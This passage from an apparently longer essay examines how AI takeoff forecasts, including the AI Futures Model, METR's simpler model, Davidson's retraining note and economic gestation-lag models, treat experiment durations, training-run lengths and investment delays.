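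For a superhuman AI researcher, which also has the research taste of the best humans, the same method gave a speedup of 417. Kokotajlo and Lifland thought this was too high and settled on 25, close to the results of two methods based on surveys. One of these starts with researchers who work 30 times faster, and so have a thirtieth of the compute for each hour of their own time. In an informal poll of six AI safety researchers, the median answer was that a tenth of the compute would slow their work to 60% of its pace. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40% for researchers at leading companies, extrapolated to 22% for a thirtieth of the compute, and got a speedup of about 7 (30 × 0.22). They then raised the speedup to 26 using guesses about the number and quality of the AI researchers.

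The six respondents were asked about having less compute, which is a different constraint from longer waits. Someone who loses nine tenths of their chips can run smaller or fewer experiments. A researcher who thinks 30 times faster also experiences a four-week run as 120 weeks, and the respondents weren't asked how much that would slow them down.

Kokotajlo and Lifland answer the objection from Amdahl's law by pointing out that AI could choose better experiments. In the ten-round project, this would mean needing fewer rounds. The forecast therefore depends heavily on how good AI can become at choosing experiments.

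### How the AI Futures Model measures experiments

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) replaced the methods behind AI 2027. It simulates a leading AI company as it develops an Automated Coder, which could replace all of the company's programmers, then a superhuman AI researcher, and finally superintelligence. The simulated company divides its computing power in fixed proportions between training, experiments and running AI programmers.

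Individual experiments have disappeared from this model. In their place is a quantity called experiment throughput, X, which measures how much experimental work the company gets through relative to today. In the notation of the earlier sections, and leaving out constants that set the scale,

X = (γ (K^ζ)^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) (L^λ)^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

dA/dt = T X A^(1−β)

- L is coding labour from people and AI together. The model first divides coding into many tasks, which can replace one another only slightly, so a kind of coding that AI does badly holds back the total.
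- λ, the parallelization exponent, is about 0.5. A hundred times as much coding labour is therefore worth as much as making the programmers ten times faster.
- K is experiment compute, and ζ is a second penalty of the same kind, set to 0.65. Ten times the compute counts as 4.5 times.
- σ, the elasticity of substitution between the two, has a median of about 0.87, within the range that Davidson preferred.
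- T is research taste, which multiplies the value of whatever experiments the company runs.

The first equation is the mixture F from the first section with an exponent on each input. The penalties apply before the inputs are combined, and neither applies to taste.

Nobody has data on an AI company whose programmers suddenly became a thousand times as productive, so the forecasters chose parameters to fit their answers to hypothetical questions, such as how much progress would slow with a tenth of the experiment compute, and how fast it would go with unlimited coding labour. For unlimited labour, their 90% range was 2 to 201 times the present rate, and the middle of that range on a logarithmic scale is 20. Setting the ceiling on the speed-up from coding labour at 20, with σ at 0.87, implies a γ of about 0.63. With those values, a tenth of the compute slows progress to 38% of its present rate,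 close to the 40% that Kokotajlo and Lifland had guessed for AI 2027. Ten times the compute speeds progress up 2.5-fold, more than the median of 185 answers to an informal Twitter poll, which was between 1.2 and 2.

The table shows X as coding labour grows, for the bottom, middle and top of that range. Experiment compute stays the same and σ is 0.87 throughout.

| Coding labour | Ceiling of 2 | Ceiling of 20 | Ceiling of 201 |
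|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| 100 times | 1.2 | 2.1 | 3.3 |
| 1 million times | 1.6 | 6.1 | 19 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 20 | 201 |

Even with a million times the labour, the company stays far below its ceiling in all but the first column. This is largely because the square root turns a millionfold increase in labour into a thousandfold one before compute is taken into account. In the model's median case, coding productivity when the Automated Coder arrives is 32 times what it would be without AI (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). With a ceiling of 20, that raises X by a factor of only about 1.8. AI 2027 had a speedup of 5 at a similar, slightly more demanding milestone.

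This is partly why the newer model's forecasts were later. With median parameters, it predicted a superhuman coder in December 2031, about five years later than one version of the AI 2027 model did. The forecasters attributed roughly one of those years to counting experiment compute, which the old model left out, and two to AI having a smaller effect on research before the superhuman coder arrives.

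X does not include a minimum time for an experiment. If coding labour were unlimited and the company had a hundred times the compute, X would be about 400 times today's level. At that rate the 60-week project would finish in about a day, even though each of its ten experiments takes four weeks. Kokotajlo acknowledged this omission in a footnote when the model came out. He wrote that the model "currently assumes experiment compute will be the bottleneck" and that he wanted to think more about limits on serial speed.

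### Research taste

Most of the acceleration in the model's fast takeoffs comes from taste, because limited compute restricts the gains from extra coding. The AI Futures Project measures taste by progress per experiment. A median researcher at the company has a taste of 1, and one at the 99.9th percentile, about 3.1 standard deviations higher, has a taste of 3.7. Each standard deviation therefore multiplies taste by about 1.5.

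AI's taste starts somewhere on this scale and rises by a constant number of standard deviations each time effective compute is multiplied by a given factor. AI replaces the researchers whose taste is worse than its own, and the company's taste is the average across the remaining researchers and AI. At first AI replaces only the weakest researchers, so the average hardly changes. Once AI makes every decision, the company's taste rises as fast as the AI's.

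Improvements in taste can then speed up further improvements in taste. Let m be the number of times taste doubles for each doubling of effective compute. With coding and compute held constant, the growth rate of software efficiency is proportional to A^(m−β), so progress accelerates if m exceeds β. This is the condition r > 1 from the first section with m in place of λ. The AI Futures Project calls this acceleration a taste-only singularity. With Lifland's median parameters, m is 0.248 and β is 0.315, so each doubling of the speed of research takes about 20% longer than the one before. Because the parameters are uncertain, doublings get faster in 38% of the simulations.

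In the ten-round project, a taste of 10 might replace all ten experiments with one. More taste can't shorten the project further, because it still needs at least one experiment. In the model, a taste of 50 speeds progress up five times as much as a taste of 10. That could be right for a whole company, which runs thousands of experiments and can use the freed chips for other good ones, but it is wrong for any single line of research that already needs only one experiment.

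Multiplying T by X also assumes that good choices fully make up for slow experiments. One critic of the same assumption in AI 2027 objected that AI research consists of many different activities, and that overall progress isn't simply the product of progress in each.

### Beyond the range of the surveys

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, questioned how far one can extrapolate these functions. The parameters of X came from imagining human researchers with ten times the compute or unlimited programmers. A superhuman researcher might get the same answer from a smaller experiment, or coordinate better, which would change the penalties λ and ζ. Kwa also pointed out that an AI nine standard deviations above the median researcher would have a taste of about 50, and he had no idea whether such an AI could find ideas 50 times better.

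The forecasters agreed that AI labour should have different penalties from human labour. They replied that the model includes an upper limit on taste, so its growth is slower than exponential in practice, and that an exponential is a good approximation near the human range. They had asked 12 people how much better top researchers are than others. The answers implied that a standard deviation is worth about as much near the top of the range as lower down. The sample is very small, but it supports the curve up to the best humans. It provides no evidence about the curve at nine standard deviations.

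Another commenter described taste as rules of thumb that researchers learn from seeing how experiments turn out, and said it becomes outdated as the field changes. In the AI Futures Model, AI's taste improves automatically as effective compute rises. If AI instead had to learn taste from new results, experiment times would matter more, because a four-week run would delay both the next discovery and the improvement in judgement that comes with it. Textbooks and interviews with experts could give AI a one-time head start.

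### What changes the takeoff forecast

With Lifland's parameters, the median simulation takes about five years to get from the Automated Coder to superintelligence. This takeoff lasts less than a year in 26% of simulations and less than three years in 43%. Its length depends most on how quickly AI gains taste. The assumptions that can extend it beyond six and a half years include two about experiments, which are the slowdown from having a tenth of the compute and the ceiling with unlimited coding. The ceiling matters mainly because the forecasters are very unsure of it.

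Lifland's own forecast was faster than the model's, with a 60% chance of a takeoff in under three years. One reason was that a company with enormous amounts of AI labour could move into kinds of research that need fewer experiments, which the model can't represent because γ, the weight on compute, is fixed. Another was AI's effect on chip design, chip production and the wider economy.

### METR's simpler model

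The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters. Changing a single one, which controls whether each doubling of AI's time horizon is easier than the last, could move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Kwa built a model with eight parameters to see how much of the complexity was necessary, and described it in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, published in February 2026. Its main equation is

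dA/dt = (H / (1−f))^α C^ζ A^(1−β)

H is the number of human researchers, C is computing power and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the remaining tasks, so at f = 0.9 each of those gets ten times as much of their time. AI is never the bottleneck on the tasks it does. As effective compute grows, f rises along an S-shaped curve and approaches 100% without reaching it.

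| | AI Futures Model | METR's model |
|---|---|---|
| Labour and experiment compute | σ about 0.87 | σ = 1 |
| Research tasks | Replace one another slightly | Cannot replace one another |
| Full automation of coding | Possible | Never quite reached |
| Research taste | Separate, multiplies progress | None |

METR's median date for AI to automate more than 99% of AI research is late 2032 in the summary and mid-2032 in the main text. A rough calculation gives nearly the same answer. With parameters in the middle of Kwa's ranges, f starts at 37.5% in January 2026, and effective compute has to grow about two-million-fold to raise it to 99%. Software initially improves fivefold a year and computing power grows 2.6-fold, so effective compute grows 13-fold a year. At that pace, the required increase takes a little under six years, so the forecast mostly extends current trends.

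In this model, 99% automation makes research only 2.6 times faster. It multiplies the labour on each remaining human task by 100, but the exponent on labour, α, is only about 0.21 in the middle of Kwa's ranges. METR still expects research output to rise 300- to 3,000-fold by 2035, mostly because computing power grows about a thousandfold over the period, which multiplies output by about 120.

Kwa had asked Lifland why the AI Futures Model doesn't simply set σ to 1. Lifland answered that unlimited compute would then produce unlimited progress even with fixed labour, which seemed implausible. Kwa found this less implausible, but guessed that a company with infinite compute would still need days to weeks to reach superintelligence. In Kwa's own equation, however, progress becomes instantaneous as C goes to infinity.

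The practical argument for σ = 1 is better. Kwa estimates that the ratio of labour to compute changes only 10- to 100-fold over the forecast period. With the parameters used for the table of X, a hundredfold increase in coding labour gives an X of 2.1 if σ is 0.87 and 2.4 if σ is 1. A millionfold increase gives 6.1 and 13, so the choice of σ would matter much more in a long takeoff, which METR's model is not meant to predict.

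### Updates during 2026

The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts three times in the following year. The April changes, described in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), concerned time horizons and moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. The formula for X did not change.

The only change that dealt with waiting came in August. Before then, a better algorithm immediately made the company's AI researchers more capable in the model. The revised model simulates the training run of the company's leading AI, so software improvements take effect only after training, but experiments still have no duration of their own. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reports that this change made takeoff somewhat slower and a very fast takeoff less likely.

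Real AI research has many more steps than the model, and some might have to happen in sequence in ways nobody had thought to include. To allow for this, Brendan Halstead, one of the forecasters, also gave each simulation a 25% chance of a minimum takeoff length of six months, set outside the model's equations. Takeoff here runs from the Automated Coder to AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The minimum is the kind of calendar limit that X lacks, but Halstead did not derive the six months from any particular experiment or process.

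In the same update, Lifland raised the estimates of how quickly AI gains research taste and of how much better the best researchers are than the median. The reason was preliminary results from a forthcoming evaluation by P-Zero Research, in which Anthropic's model Opus 5 matched human experts at research taste on tasks with checkable answers.

By November, the model's forecasts had proved too slow. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI accounted for around 80% of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) inferred from this that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even with Kokotajlo's parameters, the most aggressive in the group, the model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large so soon.

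For the new forecast, the AI Futures Project kept the model and its parameter ranges but discarded every simulation that did not match the speedup of 1.7. In the remaining simulations, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. The median was later when the simulations also had to match a speedup of 1.2 in May 2026. Several simpler extrapolations gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. All of the forecasters now expect the milestone in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down.

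None of this changed how the model treats experiments. Discarding simulations favours some parameter values, and the remaining simulations usually had AI with better taste, about equal to a median researcher's by September 2026. But a speedup of 1.7 could also mean that experiments hold research back less than the forecasters had assumed, or that companies have found ways to run shorter ones, and one overall figure isn't enough to tell these explanations apart. Lifland and colleagues looked into why the model had been wrong and reached no firm conclusion. Their February median was about three months away when they published it, which is enough time to run three four-week experiments in a row.

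## Tom Davidson's model of training runs that take months

Slow training runs delay the use of a better algorithm, just as slow experiments delay its discovery. If AI does the research, a better training method does not speed research up until the company has trained a new model with it. Tom Davidson studied the training delay in Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), more than a year before the AI Futures Project added it to its own model. In this self-described rough research note, he asks whether retraining would stop AI progress from accelerating once AI has taken over AI research.

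Davidson concludes that retraining would slow an intelligence explosion but not prevent it. In one of the note's two analyses, acceleration takes about 20% longer, and in the other, the explosion takes about three times as long. Both analyses keep the supply of chips fixed and leave out the time that experiments take.

### Spending a doubling on a shorter run

Let N be the number of times software efficiency must double before the pace of software progress doubles. A low N means fast acceleration. In the standard model from the first section, the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β), so N = 1/(λ−β). If the growth rate starts at g, the model reaches its singularity after time N/g.

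Davidson's rough estimate of N is 5, though it could be as low as 2 or above 10. A later paper by Davidson and Houlden gives the calculation behind this estimate. They use an exponent of 0.3 on labour and returns to research, r, of 2.5, which gives 1 / (0.3 × (1 − 1/2.5)), or 5.6. They describe 2.5 as close to their median for r in the cases where progress accelerates, but the distribution in their simulations has a median of 1.9 in those cases, which would make N about 7.

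With retraining, the pace of AI progress doubles only when research and training both take half as long. Five doublings of software efficiency double the pace of research. The company then uses a sixth doubling to train an equally capable model with half the compute, in half the time, rather than a more capable model with the same compute. The six doublings make software 64 times as efficient, with a factor of 32 going into better models and a factor of 2 into a shorter run.

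N therefore rises from 5 to 6. If the first doubling takes a month, all the doublings together take 7.7 months without retraining and 9.2 months with it. The delay is proportionally larger when progress would otherwise accelerate very quickly. For example, if N rises from 1 to 2, the total rises from 2 months to 3.4.

A singularity is possible only if the length of the run keeps shrinking towards zero. At this rate, a 100-day run would still last three days after 30 doublings of software efficiency, a billionfold improvement.

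Halving the run may use up more than one doubling of software. Davidson and Houlden count a doubling of training efficiency as about two doublings of software, because a more capable model is worth more than doubling the number of copies of the old one. Halving the run would then use up as many as two doublings, which would raise N from 5 to 7 and make the delay about 40%. On the other hand, Davidson assumes that research stops while a model trains. In practice researchers keep improving software during a run, which reduces the delay.

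Davidson and Houlden also replaced N with N + 1 in their simulations of full automation, and the results hardly changed. The chance of fitting at least three years of AI progress into one year was 57% with retraining and 56% without. For ten years, it was 19% with retraining and 17% without. The slight increases may be due to chance, or to their rule also letting runs grow longer again when progress slows, which reduces the slowdown. Retraining has little effect in these simulations because few of them accelerate quickly. N is 20 with their median parameters, and 2.3 even with the most aggressive combination of parameters.

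### Half the compute in half the time

The argument assumes that halving the compute a training run needs also halves the time it takes. Davidson warns that retraining could slow an intelligence explosion much more if companies cannot divide the computation well enough among their chips.

A better algorithm can save compute by reducing the number of training steps or the compute each step needs. Reducing the number of steps shortens the run in proportion, but using less compute per step shortens it only if the same chips can finish each step sooner.

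Davidson and Houlden describe an improvement that does both. If a model half the size can do the same work, it should also need about half as much training data, according to DeepMind's Chinchilla paper. Each piece of data then takes half the computation, so total compute falls to a quarter. But if each step handles as much data as before, the number of steps only halves. The run takes a quarter of the time only if each step also takes half as long.

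In the previous example of a 28-day run, 24 days of the work could be split across extra chips, but the other four could not. If better algorithms repeatedly halve only the part that can be split, the run falls to 16 days, then 10, then 7, but it can never fall below 4. With that four-day minimum, the company could train at most about 90 models a year, one after another. Phil Trammell's model, discussed later, deals with limits of this kind on dividing a computation.

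### A sudden start with a 100-day run

Davidson's second analysis is a spreadsheet. It starts on the day a company finishes training an AI that can do all of its research, after a run of 100 days. The company then uses half of the compute from that run to look for better algorithms and the other half to keep training the AI. The description of the main case amounts to two equations:

dR/dt = E / 60

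dE/dt = R^1.5 / (2D)

- R is all the research done so far.
- E is all the training done so far, with more weight on computation that used better algorithms. The AI's productivity rises in proportion to E.
- D is the length of the first run in days, and t is also in days.
- R^1.5 is the efficiency of the training algorithms.

R and E both start at 1. Better algorithms make little difference at first, because the new training is small compared with the 100 days already done. The AI is 1.6 times as productive after 60 days, 2.5 times after 100 and 13 times after 200. (The note also gives 100 times for day 200, but that conflicts with its table and the equations.) After that, growth becomes explosive.

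For comparison, a second spreadsheet applies every improvement to the AI immediately. The table shows how many months each version takes to get from full automation to the singularity.

| N | No retraining | First run of 100 days | First run of 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 (main case) | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 2 | 3 | 10 | not calculated |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

Retraining makes the explosion take 3 to 3.5 times as long if the first training run lasts 100 days, and 2 to 2.5 times as long if it lasts 30 days.

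The note labels N differently in its two sets of results. For the 100-day run, N has the meaning used so far. For the 30-day run, the label describes the number of times software doubles when cumulative research doubles, which is r in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025). The numbers fit only the first meaning, since the explosion takes longer as N rises, but a higher r would shorten it. The formula N/g, with the initial doubling times from the spreadsheet, also gives roughly the right figures for the column without retraining: 9, 5, 3 and 1 months. The two quantities are easy to confuse. When λ is 1, N equals r/(r − 1), so an r of 1.5 gives an N of 3, and an r of 3 gives an N of 1.5.

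The main case therefore has an r of 1.5 and no penalty for adding researchers in parallel. With the exponent of 0.3 that Davidson and Houlden use, the same r would make N equal to 10. The spreadsheet's explosion, before retraining slows it down, is faster than Davidson's best guess.

The equal split of compute between research and training is another guess. By an estimate mentioned earlier, final training runs used only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. The equations give 21 months if training gets a tenth of the compute, and 15 months, close to the spreadsheet's 16, if it gets half.

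### New models from scratch

The spreadsheet assumes that the company keeps training the same AI and that each day's training makes it a little better immediately. The word "scratch" in the note's title suggests a slower process, in which the company trains each new model from nothing and keeps using the old one until the run ends. Ege Erdil built a version of the spreadsheet that works this way, but Davidson does not report its results.

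Starting from scratch could take longer. Suppose the company waits 60 days before starting a new model. Its AI researchers do not improve in the meantime, so cumulative research doubles and the algorithms become 2.8 times as efficient. A 100-day run on half the chips then produces a model with 1.4 times the effective training of the original, ready on day 160. With continuous retraining, the AI would already be about six times as productive by that day.

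The assumption of continuous retraining is also generous because it treats all earlier training as still useful. This is reasonable for improvements such as better data or a better way of updating the same model. But a new architecture may not be able to use what the old model learned, in which case the company would have to start training again. The 16 months in the main case is therefore not an upper limit.

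### How long frontier runs take

Davidson attributes the disagreement between the two analyses to what happens before full automation. In the spreadsheet, software progress is already about ten times faster than today when full automation arrives, but runs still take 100 days. In the other analysis, runs shorten as progress speeds up, so by that point a run would take about ten days. Solving the equations for a ten-day first run gives a delay of about a third, the same as raising N from 3 to 4. The two analyses therefore agree when they start with runs of the same length.

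Which one is more realistic depends on whether companies shorten their runs as AI gradually takes over research. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the training time of the largest language models had grown by a factor of 1.4 a year since 2020. Most of the increase came early. In Epoch AI's list of training times, GPT-3 took 15 days in 2020 and Google's PaLM took 64 in 2022. All six models on the list that used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, from GPT-4 in 2023 to Grok 3 in 2025, took between 89 and 104 days. Grok 3 used 17 times as much compute as GPT-4 but took five fewer days, so companies were able to scale up with more and faster chips instead of longer runs.

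The list ends in July 2025, but there is more recent evidence about pretraining. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines how well 13 OpenAI models predict text from the company's own code. The models' prediction error has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Better algorithms, more chips and longer runs could all have contributed, so this result does not settle how long runs take.

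Epoch AI also calculated the longest run that makes economic sense. A company that waits before starting a run can use better algorithms and chips. Suppose these together improve at a continuous rate g, and the company wants the best possible model by a fixed date. A run of length L has to start L earlier, with technology that is worse by a factor of e^(−gL). What it achieves is proportional to

L × e^(−gL)

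which is largest when L = 1/g. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms become 3 times as efficient each year and that chips do 1.35 times as much computing per dollar. Then g is 1.4 a year and the best length is 8.6 months. If runs kept growing at the rate of recent years, they would reach that length around May 2027.

If research speeds up so that g doubles, the same formula halves L, which is the rule Davidson assumes. If software efficiency doubles every month, as in the spreadsheet, and chips stay the same, the best run lasts 44 days. That is between the 30-day and 100-day cases, so it implies a delay by a factor of between 2 and 3. Runs would not start to shorten immediately, however, because a 90-day run becomes too long only when efficiency rises almost 60-fold a year.

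Shorter runs let new models start helping with research sooner, but the formula leaves out this benefit. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a companion report to Davidson's note, predicts that companies would choose much shorter runs during such an explosion, because any model that took months to train would soon be out of date.

It is less clear whether companies choose run lengths this way. *Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"* tested an earlier version of Epoch AI's model and found that past runs exceeded only the shortest of its upper limits, but the data did not support the model's account of how researchers behave. The 44-day figure is therefore better evidence of the run length that would benefit a company than of the length it would choose.

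Companies can already find savings large enough to shorten training runs considerably. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports that the company, which develops AI for coding, matched the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about a fiftieth of the compute. If the computation could be split efficiently across the same chips, a saving of that size would shorten a 100-day run to two days. Magic instead used the gain to increase capability, by training a model with ten times as much compute as its first.

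Forethought's companion report suggests that companies could split such gains between shorter runs and better models. If training becomes 30 times as efficient, for example, a company might cut a two-month run to a third of its length and use the remaining factor of ten to train a better model.

### Improving a model without retraining it

Some improvements need no new training run. People can write better prompts for a model, give it tools, or build software around it that breaks a long task into steps. They can also store its internal numbers less precisely, which makes it cheaper to run. A company can apply these changes in days, so the spreadsheet without retraining describes them better. Davidson thinks they could allow a very fast takeoff even if full training runs still took months.

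Forethought's companion report cites an analysis in which individual techniques of this kind, including fine-tuning (a shorter round of training on top of an existing model), were often worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and a few were worth about a hundredfold. In Davidson's main case with a 100-day first run, continuous retraining takes nearly five months to raise effective training fivefold. A technique that took a week to develop could provide a similar gain much sooner.

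However, those figures apply to particular kinds of task, and a technique that helps a model use a web browser may do little to help it design experiments. Davidson and Houlden also warn that returns may diminish steeply if the base model stays the same. If so, these techniques could sustain progress until the next training run but could not replace training runs indefinitely.

Companies have already relied on other ways to improve their models. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, describes a pause in the rapid growth of pretraining. It attributes the pause partly to a chip shortage and partly to researchers finding more efficient ways to turn compute into performance.

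Some of the methods that use less compute are also forms of training. Forethought's companion report notes that fine-tuning used to be much shorter than pretraining but was becoming longer and more important for developing new abilities. A company that skips pretraining may therefore still have to wait for a long fine-tuning run.

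## Growth models with lags between investment and output

A company that pays for a training run waits months for the better model, much as a firm that pays for a factory waits for its first products. Economists use the term "gestation lag" for the time between the start of an investment or research project and its first effect on output. They modelled these lags long before anyone applied growth theory to AI, often to explain booms and recessions.

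### Time to build

In the simplest growth models, a machine starts producing as soon as a firm pays for it. Kydland and Prescott (1982), in *Time to Build and Aggregate Fluctuations*, assumed instead that new capital takes several periods to build, and fitted their model to quarterly data for the post-war American economy. If a factory takes four quarters to build, a firm that starts one in January pays for it over the course of the year but gets no output from it until the following January.

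The model's fit to the data is disputed. *Time to Build and Aggregate Fluctuations* (1985), a later working paper with the same main title, estimated a very similar model and got conflicting results. Much of the variation in spending on buildings and equipment remained unexplained.

There is better evidence that the lags exist. Millar, Oliner and Sichel, in *Time-to-Plan Lags for Commercial Construction Projects*, found that American projects spent an average of 17 months in planning, or more than 28 months when weighted by cost. Millar (2005) estimated that investment takes at least a year to respond to a change in technology, and that productive capacity can take up to two years more. AI might do the design work for a building within days, but that would not speed up its construction.

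### How long industrial research takes

Research projects have gestation lags too. Pakes and Schankerman (1984), in *The Rate of Obsolescence of Patents*, estimated the average time between spending a dollar on research and earning the first revenue from it. They used a study of successful innovations in three industries and a survey of about 36 firms, both from around the 1960s.

| | Total lag in years | Spending to end of project | End of project to commercial use |
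|---|---|---|---|
| Electronics | 1.17 | 0.82 | 0.35 |
| Chemicals | 1.72 | 1.48 | 0.24 |
| Non-durable goods (survey) | 2.17 | 1.14 | 1.03 |
| Machinery | 2.40 | 2.09 | 0.31 |
| Durable goods (survey) | 2.62 | 1.15 | 1.47 |

Pakes and Schankerman settled on a range of 1.2 to 2.5 years for the lag between investment and output. The lag was much shorter than the projects because firms spent most of the money late. Even 2.5 years was considerably less than half the time from the start of a project to marketing, so a typical project must have taken more than five years.

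Later work shows how hard these lags are to measure. In *Patents and R&D*, Hall, Griliches and Hausman tried to estimate the lag between a firm's research spending and its patents. Their records covered so few years that they had to make assumptions about the effect of spending from before the records began.

These figures include time people spent thinking, writing specifications and setting up production. AI could shorten some of that time, so none of the figures is a fixed duration.

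The effect of a research lag depends on whether the results feed back into research effort. If effort grows at a rate that doesn't depend on the results, the lag delays technology by a few years. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario, a two-year lag reduces the ten-year rise in productivity from 33-fold to about 12-fold, which is still equal to 200 years of progress at the old pace. But if progress funds the next round of investment, the lag recurs in every round and permanently lowers the growth rate.

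### Erdil and Besiroglu's investment delay

In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) calculate how much such a lag would reduce growth. They consider an economy in which AI can do all the work people do, so investment can increase the workforce as well as the number of machines. They call growth "explosive" if output rises by at least 30% a year.

Without a lag, the economy's capital, K, grows at a constant rate g, which is the savings rate multiplied by the output from each unit of capital. Planned investment is therefore gK. With a lag, capital grows by realised investment, I, which moves gradually towards the plan:

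dK/dt = I

dI/dt = η(gK − I)

The parameter η sets how fast realised investment catches up, and 1/η is the average lag. If the average lag is three years, η is 1/3 and realised investment closes half of any gap in about two years.

In the long run, K and I grow at the same rate, x. The first equation then gives I = xK, and the second gives xI = η(gK − I). Substituting xK for I and dividing by K leaves

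x² + ηx − ηg = 0

whose positive solution is

x = (η/2) × (√(1 + 4g/η) − 1)

When η equals g, x is about 62% of g. An economy that would grow 30% a year without a lag grows about 19% a year with an average lag of 3.3 years.

Erdil and Besiroglu think lags of a few years are likely but conclude that the effect "can be safely ignored", because other parts of the calculation are much more uncertain. But in their central example, a three-year lag reduces growth from 30% a year, just enough to count as explosive, to 19%. The example uses a savings rate of 20% and their estimate that an AI system able to replace one worker would cost about $15,000. To get back to 30%, the economy would have to save 38% of its output, or the AI system would have to cost about $6,000.

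Their broader point still stands. The $15,000 figure depends on a rough estimate of how much computation a human brain does, which could easily be wrong by more than a factor of 2.5. (They also say that lags matter only if they are much longer than 18 months. That seems to come from inverting a number, and their earlier figures imply about eight months.)

### Spread-out lags and fixed lags

Erdil and Besiroglu's lag is an average, and the investments behind it arrive at very different times. With an average of three years, 28% of the money planned today has turned into capital within a year, while 14% has not done so after six years. A construction project of fixed length delivers nothing until it ends. If every investment takes exactly D years, capital grows according to

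dK/dt = g K(t − D)

and the long-run growth rate solves x = g e^(−xD). The factor e^(−xD) is the size of the economy when it planned the investments that are finishing now, relative to its size today.

The table compares the two kinds of lag. All rates are continuous, so 300% means that the economy grows 20-fold in a year.

| Growth without a lag | Spread-out lag, average three years | Fixed lag, three years |
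|---|---|---|
| 3% | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| 30% | 19% | 18% |
| 300% | 85% | 56% |

At ordinary growth rates, leaving the lag out of a model makes little difference. The lag reduces growth by a larger proportion the faster the economy would otherwise have grown, because a fast-growing economy was much smaller when the investments now coming into use were planned. With the fixed lag and 56% growth, the economy was less than a fifth of its present size at that point.

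The shape of the lag also matters more when growth is faster. When growth without the lag is 30%, growth rates under a spread-out lag and a fixed lag differ by about one percentage point, but at 300% they differ by nearly 30. The difference is greater still in a model where growth keeps accelerating. A spread-out lag slows the approach to a singularity but does not prevent it, because a little of every investment takes effect almost immediately. With an average lag of three years, 1% of an investment becomes capital within 11 days. A fixed lag prevents the singularity, as it does in the loop where AI improves AI.

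Fixed-duration experiments resemble the second kind of lag. A four-week experiment does not give a quarter of its answer after one week, although a researcher may be able to stop it early if it is clearly failing.

### Adjustment costs in GATE

Modellers can also represent slow construction as a higher price for building quickly. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) simulates a world economy that invests in AI, automates work and reinvests the proceeds. An imaginary planner decides each year how much output to consume and how much to spend on ordinary capital, AI chips and research. The planner can expand quickly but has to pay an extra amount, which economists call an adjustment cost.

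For ordinary capital, the cost of adding an amount i in a year is

i + a i² / (2K)

where K is the existing stock and a is one year by default. Adding 10% to the stock costs 5% more than the normal price, and adding 100% costs 50% more. (The paper's list of parameters says that an economy which spends the value of its whole stock in a year loses about 70% of the money. By this formula it loses 27%.)

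Chips have a much steeper cost. Let u be the year's new computing power as a share of the existing stock. The planner pays the normal price multiplied by

((1 + au)^χ − 1) / (χau)

By default, a is two years and χ, which sets how steeply costs rise, is 4. The table shows the multiple for these defaults and for the ends of the ranges that *GATE* suggests.

| New computing power in a year | Lowest settings (a = 1, χ = 3) | Default | Highest settings (a = 4, χ = 5) |
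|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of stock | 1.1 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| 100% of stock | 2.3 | 10 | 156 |
| 300% of stock | 7 | 100 | 6,200 |

Raising these costs in the online version makes it harder to expand the stock of chips, which slows the growth in computing power that automation depends on. *GATE* describes this effect without giving figures, but they can be calculated from the formula. At the default settings, adding 300% to the stock in a year costs 30 times as much as adding 100%. If a budget can add 100% to the stock in a year, a budget ten times as large adds only about 216%.

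The default value of *a*, two years, comes from a study of 635 chip factories, which took between 1.6 and 2.2 years from the start of construction to production. *GATE* thus represents this delay as a price. In the simulation, a company that pays enough can get chips this year from a factory it starts today, which is impossible in reality at any price.

This may partly explain the model's extreme early results. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that the planner would invest $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about a quarter of world output, and that the economy would grow 23% in 2027. They consider that growth rate extremely unlikely. They tried adding investor uncertainty, workers who cannot change jobs, and companies that capture only part of the benefit of their research. None of these additions puts a delay between investment and output, and even with all three,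 growth reached 12% by the time AI could do 40% of tasks.

The choice of χ is also largely a judgement. *GATE* uses a steep value because the chip supply chain is hard to expand, but does not estimate it from chip price data. In a review published by Epoch AI, Ben Golub asked for a clearer economic justification of some parts of the model and commented on its assumptions about adjustment costs. Epoch AI says the model's numbers are much less reliable than its general patterns, and advises users to check surprising results by changing the settings slightly.

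### Building capital and learning a result

A firm usually knows what its next factory is for, so it can start building before the last one is finished. With enough money, it could start ten factories at once, each taking two years to build, and have them all after two years. The lag slows growth in the models above because the economy has to earn the money for later investments from earlier ones, so saving more speeds up growth. In Erdil and Besiroglu's example with a fixed three-year lag, increasing the savings rate from 20% to 40% raises growth from 18% to 27% a year.

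Saving more does not help in the same way when the lag is in learning a result. Suppose each two-year experiment needs the result of the one before and improves a technology by 10%. The technology then improves by about 4.9% a year, and a larger budget can raise that rate only by increasing the improvement from each experiment.

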